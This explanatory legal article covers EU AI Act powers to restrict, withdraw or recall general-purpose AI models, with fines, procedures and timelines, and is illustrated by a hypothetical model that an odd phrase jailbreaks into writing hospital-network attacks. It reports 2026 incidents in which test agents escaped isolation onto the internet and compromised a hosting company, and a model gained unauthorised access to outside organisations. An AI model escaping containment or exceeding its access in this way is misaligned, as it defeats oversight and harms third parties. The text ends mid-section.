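# Legal powers to compel withdrawal or recall of general-purpose AI models

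## What does it mean to withdraw or recall an AI model?

Withdrawing a product means no longer supplying it, while recalling it means getting back or disabling the units people already have. Both terms come from product-safety law, which covers goods such as cars, toys and medicines. Lawmakers have recently begun applying them to general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The European Union's 2024 AI Act allows the European Commission, the EU's executive, to have a company restrict, withdraw or recall such a model. California's legislature passed a bill the same year, SB 1047, that would have required developers to build in a way to shut down their models, but the governor vetoed it. In June 2026, the US government issued an export-control order against two models from the company Anthropic, and Anthropic took both offline for everyone.

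The terms "withdraw" and "recall" fit physical products, such as toasters, better than AI models. A toaster is in one place at a time, and its maker can ask for it back. A model consists mainly of its weights, a very large file of numbers. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defined a weight as a number that training adjusts and that helps determine how the model turns inputs into outputs. Anyone with the file and enough computing hardware can run the model, and copying the file costs almost nothing. What a recall involves therefore depends on where the copies are and who controls them.

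*Article 3* of the AI Act, in the European Commission's online edition, defines a general-purpose AI model as one that handles a wide range of different tasks competently and can be built into other companies' products. The provider is the company that develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name, whether or not it charges.

### How a model reaches its users

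The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how the Commission interprets the Act's rules on models, give nine examples of placing a model on the market. These include a chatbot on a website, a mobile app, a cloud service, an upload to a public repository and a copy installed on a customer's own machines. How a model can be stopped depends on who holds the weights and who runs the computers. Four forms of supply account for most cases.

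A hypothetical company releases a model called Marlin and supplies it in every way it can. Most people use Marlin through the company's own app or its application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests to the company's servers and receive answers. A model supplied in either of these ways is called a hosted model, and its weights stay on the company's servers.

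Other customers rent Marlin from a cloud company that offers many developers' models. They don't hold the weights either, but the developer may not control the machines that run the model. One such service is Bedrock, run by Amazon's cloud business, AWS. AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* says that Amazon runs each developer's models in a dedicated account inside its own network, which the developer cannot access. Marlin's developer would therefore have to go through Amazon to switch off the Bedrock copy. Control can differ between services on the same cloud. Anthropic operates a platform for its models on AWS and sets the retirement dates there, while Amazon sets the dates for Anthropic's models on Bedrock.

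Customers can also fine-tune a model by training it further on their own data. A hospital, for example, might train Marlin on its records to write discharge letters. If it does this through a cloud service, the new version usually stays on the cloud company's machines, under the hospital's account. According to AWS's *Copy a customized or shared model to use in a Region* (2026), a customised model is at first available only in the account and region where the customer made it, but customers can copy some types to other regions and share models between accounts, so one fine-tune can become several. The hospital seldom takes on a provider's legal duties by fine-tuning, because the European Commission's *General FAQ* sets the threshold at more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model, which very few customers would come near.

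Finally, the company uploads Marlin's weights to a public repository, which makes it an open-weight model. People then run it on their own hardware or on rented machines, and the company may not know who they are. Controls that work for other forms of release no longer work. For example, AWS lets organisations control access to models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, but warns that this has no effect on DeepSeek models that a customer has imported or runs directly on a rented machine.

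Few models come in all four forms, and the boundaries between the forms are not always clear. While the EU was still negotiating the AI Act, the Ada Lovelace Institute observed that API access and open release give different people control over a model. It added that the two tend to blur in practice, because others imitate a model first offered through an API and release the imitation openly.

### Withdrawal, recall and the terms around them

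Some months after release, a researcher discovers that an odd phrase bypasses Marlin's safeguards and gets it to write working attacks on hospital networks. The company could respond in several ways, and people use the names for these responses loosely.

A restriction limits where, to whom or in what form the company supplies the model. For example, it might keep Marlin available only to vetted security firms. This works only if the company can tell its users apart. The legal scholar Perez (2026) recounts in *The Law of Stop* how the June 2026 order barred foreign nationals from the two Anthropic models, but became a withdrawal in practice because Anthropic could not sort users by nationality.

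Withdrawal ends further supply of a model but does not affect copies people already have. Recall extends to those copies as well. "Full shutdown", a term from California's SB 1047, is broader than recall because it would have applied to training as well as operation, and so to internal copies that no customer had used. But it would have covered only models and derivatives controlled by the developer, which makes it narrower than recall for copies on other people's computers.

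Deprecation is a company's planned retirement of its own model. Under Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, a deprecated model still works, but the company no longer recommends it. Requests to the model fail from its retirement date, and Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. Under AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*, a model on Amazon Bedrock spends at least six months in a "legacy" state before its end date. Active existing customers can use it during that time but new customers cannot, so Amazon in effect withdraws the model before disabling it.

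A rollback replaces the faulty version with an earlier one. It helps only if the earlier version lacks the fault, so in Marlin's case someone would have to check whether the odd phrase works on it too.

The table shows what each response would physically require for Marlin. In the table, "fine-tunes" means those on a cloud service. Fine-tunes that customers made on their own machines from downloaded weights belong in the last column.

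| | Provider's own service | Cloud reseller | Customer's fine-tune | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restriction | Block certain accounts or countries | Reseller blocks the same customers | Host blocks those customers' custom versions | Limit who can download from now on |
| Withdrawal | Accept no new customers, or possibly no further requests | Reseller removes Marlin from its catalogue | Accept no new fine-tuning jobs | Delete the files from the repository |
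| Recall | Refuse every request | Reseller switches off its copy | Host disables the custom versions | Every holder deletes or disables a copy |
| Full shutdown | Stop serving, training and internal use | Stop any copy the developer controls | Stop any version the developer controls | No action: the developer does not control these copies |
| Deprecation | Announce a date and refuse requests after it | Reseller follows its own timetable | Customer moves to another model before the date | End support; the copies keep working |
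| Rollback | Load the earlier version on the servers | Reseller loads the earlier version | Customer repeats the fine-tuning on the earlier version | Publish the earlier version and ask holders to switch |

Across each row, the work shifts from the provider to other people. On its own service, the provider can do everything alone, probably by changing what its servers load or accept. In the last column, a recall needs the cooperation of everyone who has the file. The "or" in the entry for withdrawal on the provider's own service is more a legal problem than a technical one.

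### Definitions written for systems

Article 3 of the AI Act defines both terms. Recall (point 16) is any measure aiming to achieve "the return to the provider" of an AI system that deployers already have, or "taking out of service or disabling the use" of that system. Withdrawal (point 17) is any measure aiming to prevent an AI system "in the supply chain" from reaching the market. A deployer is a person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. Taken literally, the definition of recall would therefore not cover a system held by someone who uses it only for personal purposes.

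Both definitions apply to AI *systems*, which the AI Act distinguishes from models. Recital 97, an explanatory passage (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu), describes models as essential components of AI systems but not as systems on their own. Similarly, an engine is an essential part of a car but is not a car. *Article 93* allows the European Commission to have the provider of a general-purpose model "withdraw or recall the model", but the Act does not define either word for models.

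The definitions of recall and withdrawal name only AI systems. This could be a drafting error, but it is hard to dismiss as one because the definitions of "provider", "placing on the market" and "making available on the market" in the same list name both AI systems and general-purpose AI models. When the EU amended the Act in 2026, it added entries on small and mid-sized companies to the list, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3* shows, but kept the old wording for recall and withdrawal.

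The gap matters little for downloaded weights, because the definitions still make sense if "model" replaces "system". In a withdrawal the provider stops offering the file, and in a recall it tries to get existing copies deleted or disabled, though it may not succeed. A hosted model is harder because the customer never receives a copy, so there is nothing to return. It is also unclear when the supply takes place. The European Commission's text defines making available as the supply of a system or model "for distribution or use" in the course of a commercial activity. If each answer Marlin gives is a new act of supply, a withdrawal cuts off every user at once and a recall adds nothing. If the company supplied Marlin when the customer opened an account, a withdrawal only turns away new customers, and the hospital keeps using the faulty model until a recall disables it. Bedrock's legacy stage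 shows that a hosted model can be closed to new customers while existing ones keep using it.

The phrase "disabling the use" would settle the matter, but it appears in the definition that covers only systems. Perez argues that only this phrase extends the Act's recall powers over systems to those already in operation, and he classes the Commission's power over models as a power over their presence on the market. If he is right and the phrase does not carry over to models, the Commission could keep Marlin from new European customers but would have a weaker case for cutting off existing ones.

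One way round this is to treat the hosted product as a system in its own right. In its guidance on AI agents, the European Commission reasons that an agent typically counts as an AI system because it usually has some form of interface, and the same reasoning would seem to cover Marlin's chatbot. It applies less well to a customer who reaches the bare model through the API, and in any case Article 93 concerns the model. A simpler answer, which seems likelier to prevail, is to apply the definitions with "model" in place of "system". Many of the best-known models are hosted, and it would be strange for the Act to include a recall power that could not affect their existing users. Still, a provider facing a fine would have good reason to argue for the narrow reading, and the Commission accepts that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. In the meantime, the Commission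 could probably avoid most of the problem by specifying the result it wants, for example that Marlin answer no further requests from the EU, instead of relying on the word "recall" alone.

### Ordering a stop, preparing for one and punishing a refusal

A definition of withdrawal or recall has no effect unless someone has the authority to apply it. Governments can order a company to withdraw a model and punish it if it refuses. They can also require companies to have the means to withdraw a model in place well before anything goes wrong. These are three separate legal powers, and a country may have one without the others.

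Binding law of these kinds is scarce. Perez examined forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found binding requirements about stopping in only seven. Some give a public authority the power to order a halt. Others oblige a private party to stop on its own initiative. The AI Act, for example, requires a deployer to stop using a "high-risk" system (the Act's category for systems in sensitive uses such as hiring) if it has reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed. Still others require systems to be designed so that they can be stopped. Only one binding provision in the set, the Commission's power in Article 93 of the AI Act, applies to a general-purpose model itself.

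The AI Act treats AI systems and models differently. It requires a high-risk system to have a stop button or something similar, but gives no public authority the right to use it. The Commission can order the withdrawal of a model, but the closest thing to a design requirement for models that Perez identifies is in a voluntary code of practice. SB 1047 would have required developers to have a shutdown capability in place before they began training. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026 but not passed by Congress, would both require developers to maintain the ability to stop a model from producing outputs and let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to use it after a defined kind of incident.

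A regulator may order a withdrawal or recall that the company has no means to carry out. If the Commission told Marlin's maker to disable the copy on a reseller's machines, and the maker had neither access to those machines nor a contract that let it insist, compliance would depend on the reseller's goodwill. If the company is able to withdraw or recall a model but no one orders it to, the decision stays with the company, which would lose revenue by doing so.

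Under the AI Act, a provider that fails to comply with a measure under Article 93 risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This gives Marlin's maker a strong reason to turn off its own servers, but the fine falls on the provider, so a person who downloaded the weights last month has no such reason to stop running the model.

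## What can the European Commission require of a model's provider?

The Commission can ask a provider for documents, test its model and request changes to it. Its strongest power is to request that the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Articles 88 to 94 of the AI Act contain these powers, and Article 101 allows fines for providers that refuse.

The powers enforce a short list of duties. Article 53 requires providers to keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Article 54 requires most providers based outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it. Article 55 covers only models with systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risk specific to the most capable models. Their providers must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report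 serious incidents and keep it secure. According to the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind artificialintelligenceact.eu, the Act presumes a model is capable enough to be in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Providers of open-source models without systemic risk need only the copyright policy and the training summary.

### Who enforces the rules and what can start a case

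Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce model providers' duties and requires it to entrust the work to the AI Office, its own department for AI (text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 88 Enforcement of the Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*). National regulators can ask the Commission to act against a model but cannot take that action themselves.

The AI Office monitors providers on its own initiative, but a company that has built a model into its own product can also complain to the Office that the model's provider has infringed Articles 53 to 55. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) explains how to do this. Such companies often know a model better than anyone else outside its provider, because Article 53 entitles them to technical information about it.

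The other route is an alert from the scientific panel, a group of up to 60 independent experts. Article 90 lets the panel warn the AI Office that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that it belongs in the systemic-risk class. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (European Commission, 2025) requires a simple majority of the panel's members for an alert, or 31 votes if the panel is full. Once the alert is complete, the AI Office has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers or close the alert. The office can ask for more information before the two weeks begin.

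### Documents, then the model itself

According to the European Commission's online text of *Article 91*, the Commission can request the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 require and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The request must give its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Suppose the maker of Marlin, the hypothetical model with a phrase that bypasses its safeguards, learned of the phrase in March and the Commission heard of it in May. The Commission would use an Article 91 request to get the company's test records for the weeks in between.

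The European Commission's *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model on two grounds. The office can check any model's compliance, but only if the information it obtained under Article 91 is insufficient. It can also investigate systemic risk without first requesting documents, but only for models with systemic risk. In both cases it must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. The office can bring in independent experts and request access to the model through an API or other technical means, including access to source code.

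Under the European Commission's procedural rules for these cases, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), access can extend to the model's weights, the servers that host it and everything the provider's own employees can see. The Commission can also require the provider to switch off logs that would record what the evaluators do, as far as necessary to keep the evaluation confidential and sound.

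Industry had objected to much of this in draft. CCIA Europe (2026), a trade association for technology companies, called the access "unlimited" and argued that evaluators should normally use an API, with deeper access only as a last resort. It also said that turning off logs conflicts with the provider's duty under Article 55 to keep the model secure. The final text keeps the power over logs, but it ties access to the objectives of the evaluation and lets providers raise concerns about the chosen experts, which CCIA Europe had wanted.

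The law firm Orrick (2024) pointed out that the AI Act does not directly empower the Commission to interview people or inspect premises when it investigates a model, though it can do both under the EU's Digital Services Act and Digital Markets Act. The Commission has to rely on what the provider hands over and on tests of the model.

### The three limbs of Article 93

Article 93(1), in the European Commission's edition, lets the Commission request that a provider do any of the following "where necessary and appropriate": (a) take steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54; (b) take measures to mitigate a risk, if an Article 92 evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk at EU level; or (c) restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it.

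Limb (a) omits Article 55, which contains the main safety duties. Suppose Marlin carries systemic risk and its maker never assessed whether the model could help someone attack a hospital. The Commission could not use limb (a) to make the company do the assessment. It could evaluate Marlin itself and then request mitigation under limb (b), or it could fine the company, because Article 101 covers infringements of the Act's "relevant provisions" generally. The drafters may have expected limb (b) to cover the duties that limb (a) omits. That fits the duty to mitigate risk reasonably well, but Article 55 also requires incident reports and cybersecurity. It seems odd that the Commission would have to evaluate a model before it could request that a company protect the weights properly.

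Limb (c) contains the most drastic measures in the article but sets no condition of its own. It does not mention a breach, an evaluation or systemic risk.

### When can the Commission request a withdrawal?

On the broadest reading of limb (c), the Commission could request the withdrawal of any general-purpose model whenever that is necessary and appropriate, including a model without systemic risk whose provider has broken no rule. The drafting supports this reading. Limb (b) has its own condition, and Article 93(3), on commitments, expressly mentions models with systemic risk, so the drafters knew how to write such limits when they wanted them. The Commission's rules on the scientific panel also allow the AI Office to respond to an alert with measures under any of Articles 91 to 93, without requiring an evaluation first.

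Most commentators describe a narrower power, with withdrawal as the most severe response to a breach or a serious risk. Christoph (2026) writes in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that the office can require measures when it identifies noncompliance or serious systemic risk, and places withdrawal at the extreme end. The law firm Wilson Sonsini says in its publication WSGR Data Advisor that the power is for "serious cases", but that phrase is the firm's interpretation and does not appear in Article 93.

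Limb (c) could also be read as covering only models with systemic risk. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, a European Commission FAQ, lists withdrawal and recall among the Commission's powers over providers of the most advanced models. But it does so in answer to a question about those models, and the answer does not exempt others.

The choice of reading would change what the Commission could do about Marlin:

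| Marlin's situation | No trigger needed | Breach or serious risk needed | Systemic-risk models only |
|---|---|---|---|
| No systemic risk; the provider never published its training summary | Withdrawal available, but hard to call necessary | The same, because there is a breach | Not available |
| Systemic risk; the provider skipped its risk assessment | Available | Available | Available |
| Systemic risk; no breach; a researcher has just reported the odd phrase | Available | Available only if the report already shows a serious risk | Available |
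| No systemic risk; no breach; some users get poor medical advice | Available if necessary and appropriate | Doubtful | Not available |

Limb (c) seems best read as requiring a breach or a serious risk. Otherwise, the Commission could pull a model from the market more easily than it could request a new safety filter, because it must carry out an evaluation before requesting the filter. A measure must also be "necessary" for some purpose, and Article 88 gives the Commission its powers to enforce the chapter on general-purpose models. Recital 164, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94 Procedural Rights of Economic Operators of the General-Purpose AI Model*, likewise describes the AI Office's task as monitoring compliance and investigating possible infringements. The Commission's procedural rules also support this reading, because they allow urgent interim measures, such as keeping a model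 off the market, only on a prima facie finding of infringement.

On that reading, the Commission could still request a withdrawal before an evaluation was finished, and limb (c) could partly make up for limb (a)'s omission of Article 55. The Commission could request that a company restrict Marlin until it had done its risk assessment, but could not request the assessment directly.

What the Commission can require then depends largely on proportionality, the general principle of EU law that a public measure must be capable of achieving its aim, go no further than necessary and not impose a burden out of proportion to the benefit. The "necessary and appropriate" test largely overlaps with this principle. If Marlin's maker can block the odd phrase with a filter in two days, a recall goes too far. If the filter fails repeatedly, restricting the model to vetted security firms might be enough.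 If that fails too, withdrawal becomes easier to justify. The Commission would also have to consider the harm to people who did nothing wrong. Withdrawal would take Marlin away from attackers, but also from a hospital that uses it to write discharge letters. CCIA Europe made a similar point about interim measures, which it said could affect a broad range of products that companies build on a model.

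The first part of the test is awkward to apply once weights have been downloaded, because a provider could argue that the measure can't achieve its aim when copies are already in circulation. The Commission could reply that slowing the spread of a dangerous model is an aim in itself. That seems right if the Commission acts in the first days after release, but less so a year later.

### A request that carries a fine

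A "request" under Article 93 of the AI Act is closer to an order than the word suggests, because a provider that declines it risks a fine. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, lets the AI Office choose between a "simple request", which the company is free to ignore, and a binding decision when it investigates certain AI *systems*. The Act's articles on models contain no such choice.

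Articles 91 and 92 say that the provider shall supply the information or access, but Article 93 has no matching sentence about measures. To fill this gap, the Future of Life Institute relies on Article 53(3), which obliges providers to cooperate with the Commission. The omission probably makes little difference, because Article 101 makes failure to comply with a requested measure a ground for a fine in its own right.

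The Commission normally has to hear the provider before making the request. Article 94 gives providers the procedural rights that companies have under the EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance, the checking of products already on sale. According to Orrick, these include a right to be heard before the authority takes a measure, except in an emergency. A provider could probably also challenge the request in the EU courts, as an act with legal effects, without waiting for a fine, but no court has ruled on this yet.

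### Ending a case with commitments

The AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider before it requests a measure. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers measures to reduce the risk during that dialogue, Article 93(3) lets the Commission make the offer binding by decision and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this with EU competition law, where companies often offer to change their behaviour and the Commission closes the case without finding an infringement.

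This could appeal to Marlin's maker. The company might offer to block the odd phrase within ten days, pay outside testers to look for similar ones every month, and report the results to the AI Office. If the Commission accepts, Marlin stays on the market and the company avoids the request for withdrawal. The Commission gets a specific, enforceable promise much sooner than it could win a contested case, but it risks accepting a loosely worded promise that closes the matter without fixing much.

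Only providers of models with systemic risk can settle this way, and only by offering to reduce a systemic risk. A provider that lacks a copyright policy can't use this procedure to settle that failure, but it can correct it by adopting a policy.

The Act contains little on what happens if a provider breaks its commitments. The European Commission's procedural rules allow it to reopen closed proceedings for a fine if the provider does not respect them. But Article 101 does not list a broken commitment as a separate ground for a fine, whereas the 2026 amendments list it as one for the AI systems that the AI Office supervises. The Commission could argue that the provider has breached its duty to cooperate. It could also request the withdrawal that the commitments had averted, and fine the provider if it refused.

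### How large the fine can be

The European Commission's *Article 101* sets a single ceiling on fines, 3% of turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, for every failure it covers, from an incomplete answer to a refusal to withdraw a model. Christoph gives a lower ceiling, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, for providers that ignore information requests or refuse access for an evaluation. The 1% figure seems to come instead from Article 99(5), where, as Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* notes, it applies to misleading information under the Act's separate scheme of penalties.

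Suppose Marlin's maker had a turnover of €20 billion last year and refuses a request to withdraw the model. The Commission can fine it up to €600 million, which is 3% of its turnover, because that is more than the fixed limit of €15 million. The fixed limit applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million, and it can be a much larger share of their turnover. For a start-up with a turnover of €40 million, it is 37.5%.

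A large company might still find it cheaper to refuse. If Marlin brings in half of the €20 billion and a fifth of that comes from the EU, European customers pay €2 billion a year for it. The maximum fine would be less than four months of that European revenue. The fine alone might not be enough to make the company comply, though it would have other reasons to do so, such as protecting its reputation and its dealings with the same regulator over its next model. The Digital Services Act allows fines of up to 6% of turnover, twice as much.

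The Commission can fine a provider only if it finds that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. This gives some protection to a provider that deletes Marlin's files from the repository and asks every known holder to do the same, but still cannot get all the copies back. The Commission must also send the provider its preliminary findings and give it a chance to answer. In setting the amount, it considers the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, as well as any commitments the provider has made. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

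### No off switch and probably no daily penalty

None of these articles lets the Commission shut down a model itself, either by logging in to the provider's servers or by sending its own officials to stop them. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) quotes a distinction between compulsion, which is within the Commission's powers, and coercion, which is not. The Commission can fine a provider that refuses to comply, but physical enforcement inside a member state needs that state's authorities.

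Regulators often impose periodic penalty payments on a company that refuses to comply, and the sum grows each day until it does. The Act does not make clear whether the Commission can impose them on a model's provider. Article 101 mentions a "periodic penalty payment" once, in the sentence on how to fix the amount, and the procedural rules set time limits for such payments. But no provision gives the Commission the power to impose one on a model's provider, or sets a rate. The phrase is probably left over from an earlier draft or another law. A court would be unlikely to treat it as authority for a penalty, since EU law generally requires a clear legal basis for penalties.

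Different rules apply to AI systems. Since the 2026 amendments, the AI Office has had exclusive charge of most systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, which would include Marlin's chatbot. For these systems, the office can inspect business premises, order a withdrawal or recall, and impose periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover for each day of delay. On a turnover of €20 billion, that is up to about €2.7 million a day. At that rate, the penalties would take 219 days to reach €600 million, the maximum for defying a request about the model, and would keep rising after that.

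If the Commission wanted to take Marlin's chatbot offline, it might therefore prefer to proceed against the chatbot as a system. It would then have to show a breach of the rules on systems, such as the duty to tell people that they are talking to an AI, and the odd phrase may not amount to a breach. An order against the chatbot also might not cover API customers.

### Which models and activities the powers cover

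The Act applies to providers that place a model on the EU market, wherever they are based. The Future of Life Institute thinks the rules might also cover a company that sells its model only outside the EU, if a customer builds the model into a product and sells that product in Europe. No authority has confirmed this.

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them took effect a year later. Providers of models that were already on the market before 2 August 2025 generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, so the later deadline does not apply to that model.

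The uncertainty about limb (c) matters in practice because of the transition period. Suppose Marlin had gone on sale in June 2025. Its provider would not yet have to meet the duties in Articles 53 and 55, so there would be no breach to justify a withdrawal. If limb (c) needs no trigger, the Commission could request a withdrawal anyway. If it needs a breach or a serious risk, the Commission would have to rely on the risk alone, and the provider would surely reply that it had until August 2027 under the Act to deal with that risk.

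The Act does not apply to AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development (Article 2(6)). It also does not apply to research, testing and development of a system or model before it goes on the market or into service, though it does cover testing in real-world conditions (Article 2(8)).

Two accidents during testing in the summer of 2026 led to a dispute over these clauses. Perez recounts that OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities with reduced safeguards in July when about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to communicate and escaped onto the internet. About 700 of them compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the other accident, an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office sent both companies information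 requests, and Euronews asked in *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) whether the Act covers models that escape a test environment. Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers think the research exemption covers such testing.

The lawyers' position rests on a plain reading of Article 2(8). The clause covers a company's testing of a model before release and makes no exception for tests that go badly. The exception for real-world testing is of limited help to the Commission, because the Act defines such testing as the planned trial of a *system* for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, which does not include an agent breaking out of a sandbox.

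But the exemption in Article 2(8) must be narrower than it first appears. It covers only the period before a model goes on the market, so it would not protect further tests of a model that the company already sells. Some duties also begin before release. According to the European Commission's FAQ, providers must notify the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, and Article 55 requires them to assess systemic risks from a model's development, sale and use. Article 55's reference to development would have little effect if all pre-release work fell outside the Act. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release, though this power is not stated in Article 92.

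The information requests have a stronger legal basis than a request for measures would. Both companies already sell models in the EU, and the Commission is entitled to any information it needs to assess whether they keep those models secure. How a company contained an unreleased model in July is decent evidence of how it contains its other models. The companies' answers could justify measures against a model on the market even if the test itself was exempt.

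Limb (c) would be of little use against a model that the company has never released, because there would be no supply to stop and no copies to take back. To get better containment for such a model, the Commission would have to persuade the company in a dialogue or request mitigation under limb (b). A request under limb (b) would first require an evaluation of the model, which the company may argue is outside the Commission's authority.

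## How fast can the Commission act?

In an emergency, the Commission can probably request the withdrawal of a model within a day. In an ordinary case, it may need months to gather evidence, and it must then give the provider at least ten working days to respond before making the request. In July 2026, it adopted rules that let it order urgent "interim measures" before it opens a case for a fine, though it may not have had the power to adopt that part of the rules. By 6 December 2026, four months after its enforcement powers took effect, it had sent companies requests for information but had not announced a request to withdraw any model.

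### From information request to withdrawal

An ordinary case can have five steps. The Commission asks for information, evaluates the model, holds a structured dialogue if it thinks one would help, hears the provider and then requests a measure. The law sets a minimum time only for the hearing, and no maximum for any step.

The Commission sets the deadline for each information request. Its procedural rules, Implementing Regulation 2026/1755, require it to weigh the provider's right to be heard against the need to keep the case moving. It can extend a deadline if the provider gives good reasons before it expires. A provider that doesn't answer can cause further delay. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the Commission follows an unanswered request with a second one, and the company risks a fine if it ignores that too.

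An evaluation is likely to take longer. The AI Office consults the AI Board, and the Commission then adopts a decision specifying what access it wants and by when. To find outside experts, the Commission normally publishes a call for applicants, but it can also keep a standing list or appoint members of the scientific panel directly, which is probably the quickest option. The final rules don't set a length for the evaluation itself and leave that to the Commission. In *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, written for the Future of Life Institute, Uuk (2026) had asked for periods that match the model's complexity and risk, because outside evaluators broadly agree that longer access makes evaluations more thorough.

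Suppose the Commission hears about Marlin's odd phrase and gives the company three weeks to hand over its test records. It then spends six weeks evaluating the model and two weeks on the hearing. It could request a withdrawal after eleven weeks if nobody asks for an extension and there is no dialogue.

The Commission can skip most of these steps if it already has the evidence. For example, if Marlin's maker has clearly not published its training summary, the Commission can go straight to the hearing, although withdrawal would be a harsh response to a missing document. The shortest ordinary case therefore takes a little over two weeks, but there is no maximum, because almost no deadlines bind the Commission itself, apart from the two weeks it has to respond to an alert from the scientific panel.

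### Ten working days, unless the case is urgent

Article 18 of the EU's market surveillance regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), sets out the details of the right to be heard. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*, Article 18 applies to model providers "mutatis mutandis", meaning with the necessary changes. Before taking a measure, an authority must give the company an appropriate period to be heard, "not less than 10 working days". The measure must state its exact grounds, and the authority must tell the company how to challenge it and by when.

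If the Commission wrote to Marlin's maker on Monday 1 March 2027, the ten working days would run from 2 March to 15 March. The Commission could request the withdrawal on 16 March.

Article 18 also makes an exception that lets the authority act before hearing the company if urgency makes a hearing impossible and the urgency concerns health, safety or another public interest that the relevant law protects. The authority must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the measure. If criminals were already using the odd phrase to attack hospitals, the Commission could reasonably request a restriction or withdrawal the same day. It would have a weaker case if a researcher had found the phrase in private and told only the company, because waiting two more weeks would probably do little harm.

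The exception matters more for AI models than for most products. During an ordinary hearing, anyone can keep downloading an open-weight model, and a later withdrawal would not remove those copies.

### The 21 days belong to fining cases

Under the Commission's procedural rules, a provider has at least 21 days to reply in writing to the preliminary findings that come before a fine. This period is separate from the ten working days and does not delay a request to withdraw the model.

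The draft rules allowed only 14 days, according to CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026). The trade association CCIA Europe called that too short in its *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026) and asked for at least four weeks, or up to two months in complex cases. The Commission settled on 21 days.

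The longer period does delay the consequences of a refusal. If Marlin's maker refused to withdraw the model on 16 March, the Commission would still have to prepare its findings, wait at least three weeks, read the reply and adopt a decision before it could impose a fine. The company might keep selling the model throughout.

The Commission is under little pressure to act quickly. It has five years from the conduct to impose a fine, and the period starts again each time it takes a step in the case, up to a total of ten years. Inviting the provider to a structured dialogue counts as a step, so the Commission can talk to the provider first without losing the chance to impose a fine.

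### Interim measures

Article 5(3) of the procedural rules lets the Commission order interim measures by decision. The Commission published a draft of the rules on 12 March 2026 and adopted the final version on 20 July. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), the rules took effect on 10 August, eight days after the Commission's enforcement powers did.

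An interim measure has several conditions, and the Commission must meet all of them:

- **It comes before proceedings for a fine.** Article 5(3) applies only before the Commission formally opens such a case.
- **The matter is urgent.** The Commission would have to explain why it cannot wait for the ordinary procedure.
- **There is a risk of serious damage.** The damage can be to health, to "safety requirements" or to another public interest covered by the AI Act. The odd phrase "safety requirements" appears to come from the urgency exception in Article 18, which has very similar wording. The Act's public interests include fundamental rights, so the risk need not be physical.
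- **There appears to be an infringement.** The Commission needs a "prima facie" finding, which means that the evidence points to a breach on first examination. It does not have to finish its investigation.

Article 5(3) names only one measure, preventing a model from being made available on the market. The word "including" comes before it, so others are possible. For Marlin, the Commission might want to block new customers, allow access only to vetted security firms or stop the service in the EU altogether.

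Uuk wanted the rules to confirm that they cover models already on sale. The Commission didn't add this, but the rules probably do cover them, because in the AI Act "placing on the market" means making a model available for the first time, while "making available" also covers later supply. PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, likewise read the draft as a power to pull a model off the market. But the doubt described earlier about existing users of a hosted model remains.

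Uuk also asked the Commission to drop the first condition, calling it "an arbitrary constraint", because the Commission can discover urgent risks during a long investigation. The criticism seems right. If the Commission opened a case over Marlin's missing risk assessment and discovered active attacks a month later, it could no longer order interim measures over the same conduct, though it could still make an urgent request under Article 93. The condition also gives the Commission a reason to delay opening a formal case if it thinks it might need an urgent order.

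CCIA Europe objected that Article 5(3) gives the provider no right to be heard. It wanted the Commission to delete the provision, or at least to add that right and require evidence of a "direct and immediate" risk. The final text keeps the provision without these changes. But Article 94 of the AI Act already gives providers the hearing right in Article 18, and procedural rules adopted under the Act cannot remove it. A provider would therefore probably get a hearing before the Commission acted if there was time, or soon afterwards if not.

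The table compares an interim measure with the two ways of using Article 93.

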